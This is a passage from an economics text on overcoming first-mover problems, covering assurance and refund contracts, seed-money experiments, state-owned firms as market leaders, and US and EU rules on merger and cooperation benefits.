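To make these offers, the authority has to know each owner's costs and justify paying one owner €80,000 and another nothing. Chan also shows that, for a public good, the dealmaker should start with the people who value it least, because those who value it most will accept worse terms once the others have joined. The offers also have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if they are private and a person who receives an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers haven't changed.

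Chan notes that the problem is much easier when a contract can depend on what other people do. The price guarantee works this way, since what the authority owes depends on how many others build. So do the prices that Weyl's platforms use to avoid coordination failure. Suppose the city owned the land and let each builder keep just over €600,000 from the sale of a home, whatever the price. If only 200 homes went up, the city would have to add €480,000 to each sale. But every site would be worth building on at those terms, so all 1,000 homes would go up. The city would collect about €640 million, and builders would be left with €300 million after costs. The city would capture most of the gain that a private leader would have kept, though it would have to own the land and observe true sale prices.

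### Promising a refund

When people must fund something together, a promise to refund their money if the appeal falls short can replace a large early gift. The ten donors in the earlier example, who each value a $3,000 computer at $500, might all give nothing. With a refund, a donor who offers money loses nothing if the appeal fails, and gains if the others come within $500 of the target.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) proved in *Provision of Public Goods* that this is enough if donors allow for one another's small mistakes and never make an offer that another offer would always match or beat. The group then buys the computer whenever it is worth more to them than it costs. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the computer is worth to everyone else. If they don't, a donor may gamble on a smaller gift, and the appeal may fail.

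Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, is less confident in plain refunds. If agreeing to contribute takes any effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect the others to stay at home will stay at home too. Tabarrok's solution is to pay the people who agreed if the project fails. Suppose an organiser asks each of the ten donors to sign up for $310 and promises every signer $20 if anyone refuses. If the other nine sign, the tenth donor gains $190 by signing and nothing by refusing. If somebody else refuses, he gains $20 by signing. Signing is therefore best whatever the others do, so all ten sign, and the organiser makes $100 without paying any compensation.

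This depends on knowing what people are willing to pay. One donor who valued the computer at only $300 would refuse, and the organiser would owe the other nine $180. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In that case, a profit-seeking organiser who makes offers to a large group succeeds only half the time, even though the good costs nothing to produce.

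The Florida appeal tested plain refunds as well as seed money. Across its three levels of seed money, the 1,500 households with a refund promise gave $3,017, 21 per cent more than the $2,492 from the 1,500 without one. The promise led to larger gifts but did not attract more donors. List and Lucking-Reiley found that the promise never affected whether the centre could buy a computer. The centre had to return the cheques from two failed appeals, which left it with $1,775 from the households with a refund promise, while it kept all $2,492 from the others.

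The returned cheques are not a loss to society, since the donors still have the money. But the experiment gives little reason to think refunds could replace a first mover, since seed money raised gifts far more than refunds did.

### A state-owned firm as the leader

A government can also own one of the firms in a market with few sellers. In 1989 Giovanni De Fraja and Flavio Delbono showed that welfare can be lower when that firm tries to maximise welfare than when it maximises profit like its rivals.

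Suppose five firms, one of them state-owned, sell to buyers who take Q units at a price of 100 − Q euros, and each firm's xth unit costs about x euros to make.

| | State firm's output | Each private firm's output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five maximise profit | 14.3 | 14.3 | €28.57 | 4,082 |
| State firm maximises welfare, all choose together | 25 | 12.5 | €25 | 4,063 |
| State firm maximises welfare and goes first | 18.2 | 13.6 | €27.27 | 4,091 |
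| First best | 16.7 | 16.7 | €16.67 | 4,167 |

If all the firms choose together, the state firm takes its rivals' output as fixed and expands until its last unit costs as much as the price. Its rivals respond by making less. The state firm ends up spending €25 on a unit that a private firm could have made for €12.50. Buyers gain from the lower price, but the waste in production is larger than their gain. With only one or two private rivals, the waste is smaller and the state firm raises welfare.

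A state firm that goes first can allow for its rivals' response. Each unit it makes displaces two-thirds of a private unit, so it stops adding output when its own wedge has fallen to two-thirds of its rivals' wedge. It does better than a profit-maximising firm, though here the difference is only €9.

Once the other firms have chosen their output, the public leader is tempted to expand its own to about 22.7 units, whereas a private leader in a quantity market is tempted to cut back. The public firm therefore needs a commitment that keeps its output down, such as a limited plant. The government could also change the firm's objective. In this example, a firm that weighs welfare and its own profit equally will choose 18.2 units without going first. Selling some of the firm's shares to private owners might have much the same effect.

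### What competition authorities ask

Firms sometimes tell competition authorities that a merger or an aggressive expansion will raise welfare. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, the agencies presume harm if a merger raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and either the index ends up above 1,800 or the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market. The firms can respond with evidence of benefits, but they must show that they could not get these benefits without merging, that the evidence doesn't rest on their own predictions, and that the benefits would prevent competition in that market from declining.

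The European Union's 2004 merger guidelines, which the Commission began to review in 2025, similarly require that the benefits depend on the merger, can be verified and reach consumers. US and EU authorities are very unlikely to accept such benefits as a justification for a merger that comes close to creating a monopoly.

These tests are stricter than a comparison of total welfare. The leader who kept every rival out by making 61.7 units raised welfare by €512 compared with free entry, but buyers lost €908, so the argument would fail. The benefits must also depend on the merger. If two of ten equal firms claim that merging will make them a leader and raise output, as happens in the model, they would have to explain why neither could become a leader alone.

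The index would be little help there. Calculated from the shares before the merger, it rises only from 1,000 to 1,200, which is too low to trigger the US presumption. If the merged firm did become the leader, the index would rise to about 3,080, and output would also be higher.

A dominant firm in the EU has to justify harmful conduct in much the same way. In *Post Danmark* (2012), the Court of Justice required such a firm to show that its conduct produces efficiency gains, that the conduct is necessary for those gains, that the gains counteract the harm to competition and consumers, and that effective competition remains.

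Building ahead of rivals is not necessarily unlawful. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against du Pont, which had expanded its titanium dioxide plants to capture most of the growth in demand. The commissioners considered the expansion reasonable given the firm's lower costs and the demand it expected.

Firms sometimes claim that nobody dares to go first. If one manufacturer switches to a cleaner but more expensive material, it may lose customers to those that don't, so all of them wait. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms may agree to switch together even if this restricts competition, as long as the agreement brings real benefits, is necessary to achieve them, gives buyers a fair share of them and leaves some competition in place.

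A first mover's disadvantage can help show that the agreement is necessary. This argument is weak if the law already requires the change or if enough buyers would pay extra for the cleaner product. Benefits outside the market count only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the buyers. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for instance, also breathe the cleaner air. A benefit that goes mainly to people in other countries would count in total welfare but not in favor of the agreement.

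The Commission had accepted an agreement of this kind before. In 1999 it allowed Europe's washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In July 2025 it gave informal guidance to the port operator APM Terminals, which wanted to join other operators in buying electric vehicles for moving containers. Few ports were ordering these vehicles, so manufacturers built few and charged high prices. The Commission did not object, subject to safeguards. A joint order can do what the large housing developer did, because it gives manufacturers a volume of sales that no single port could promise.
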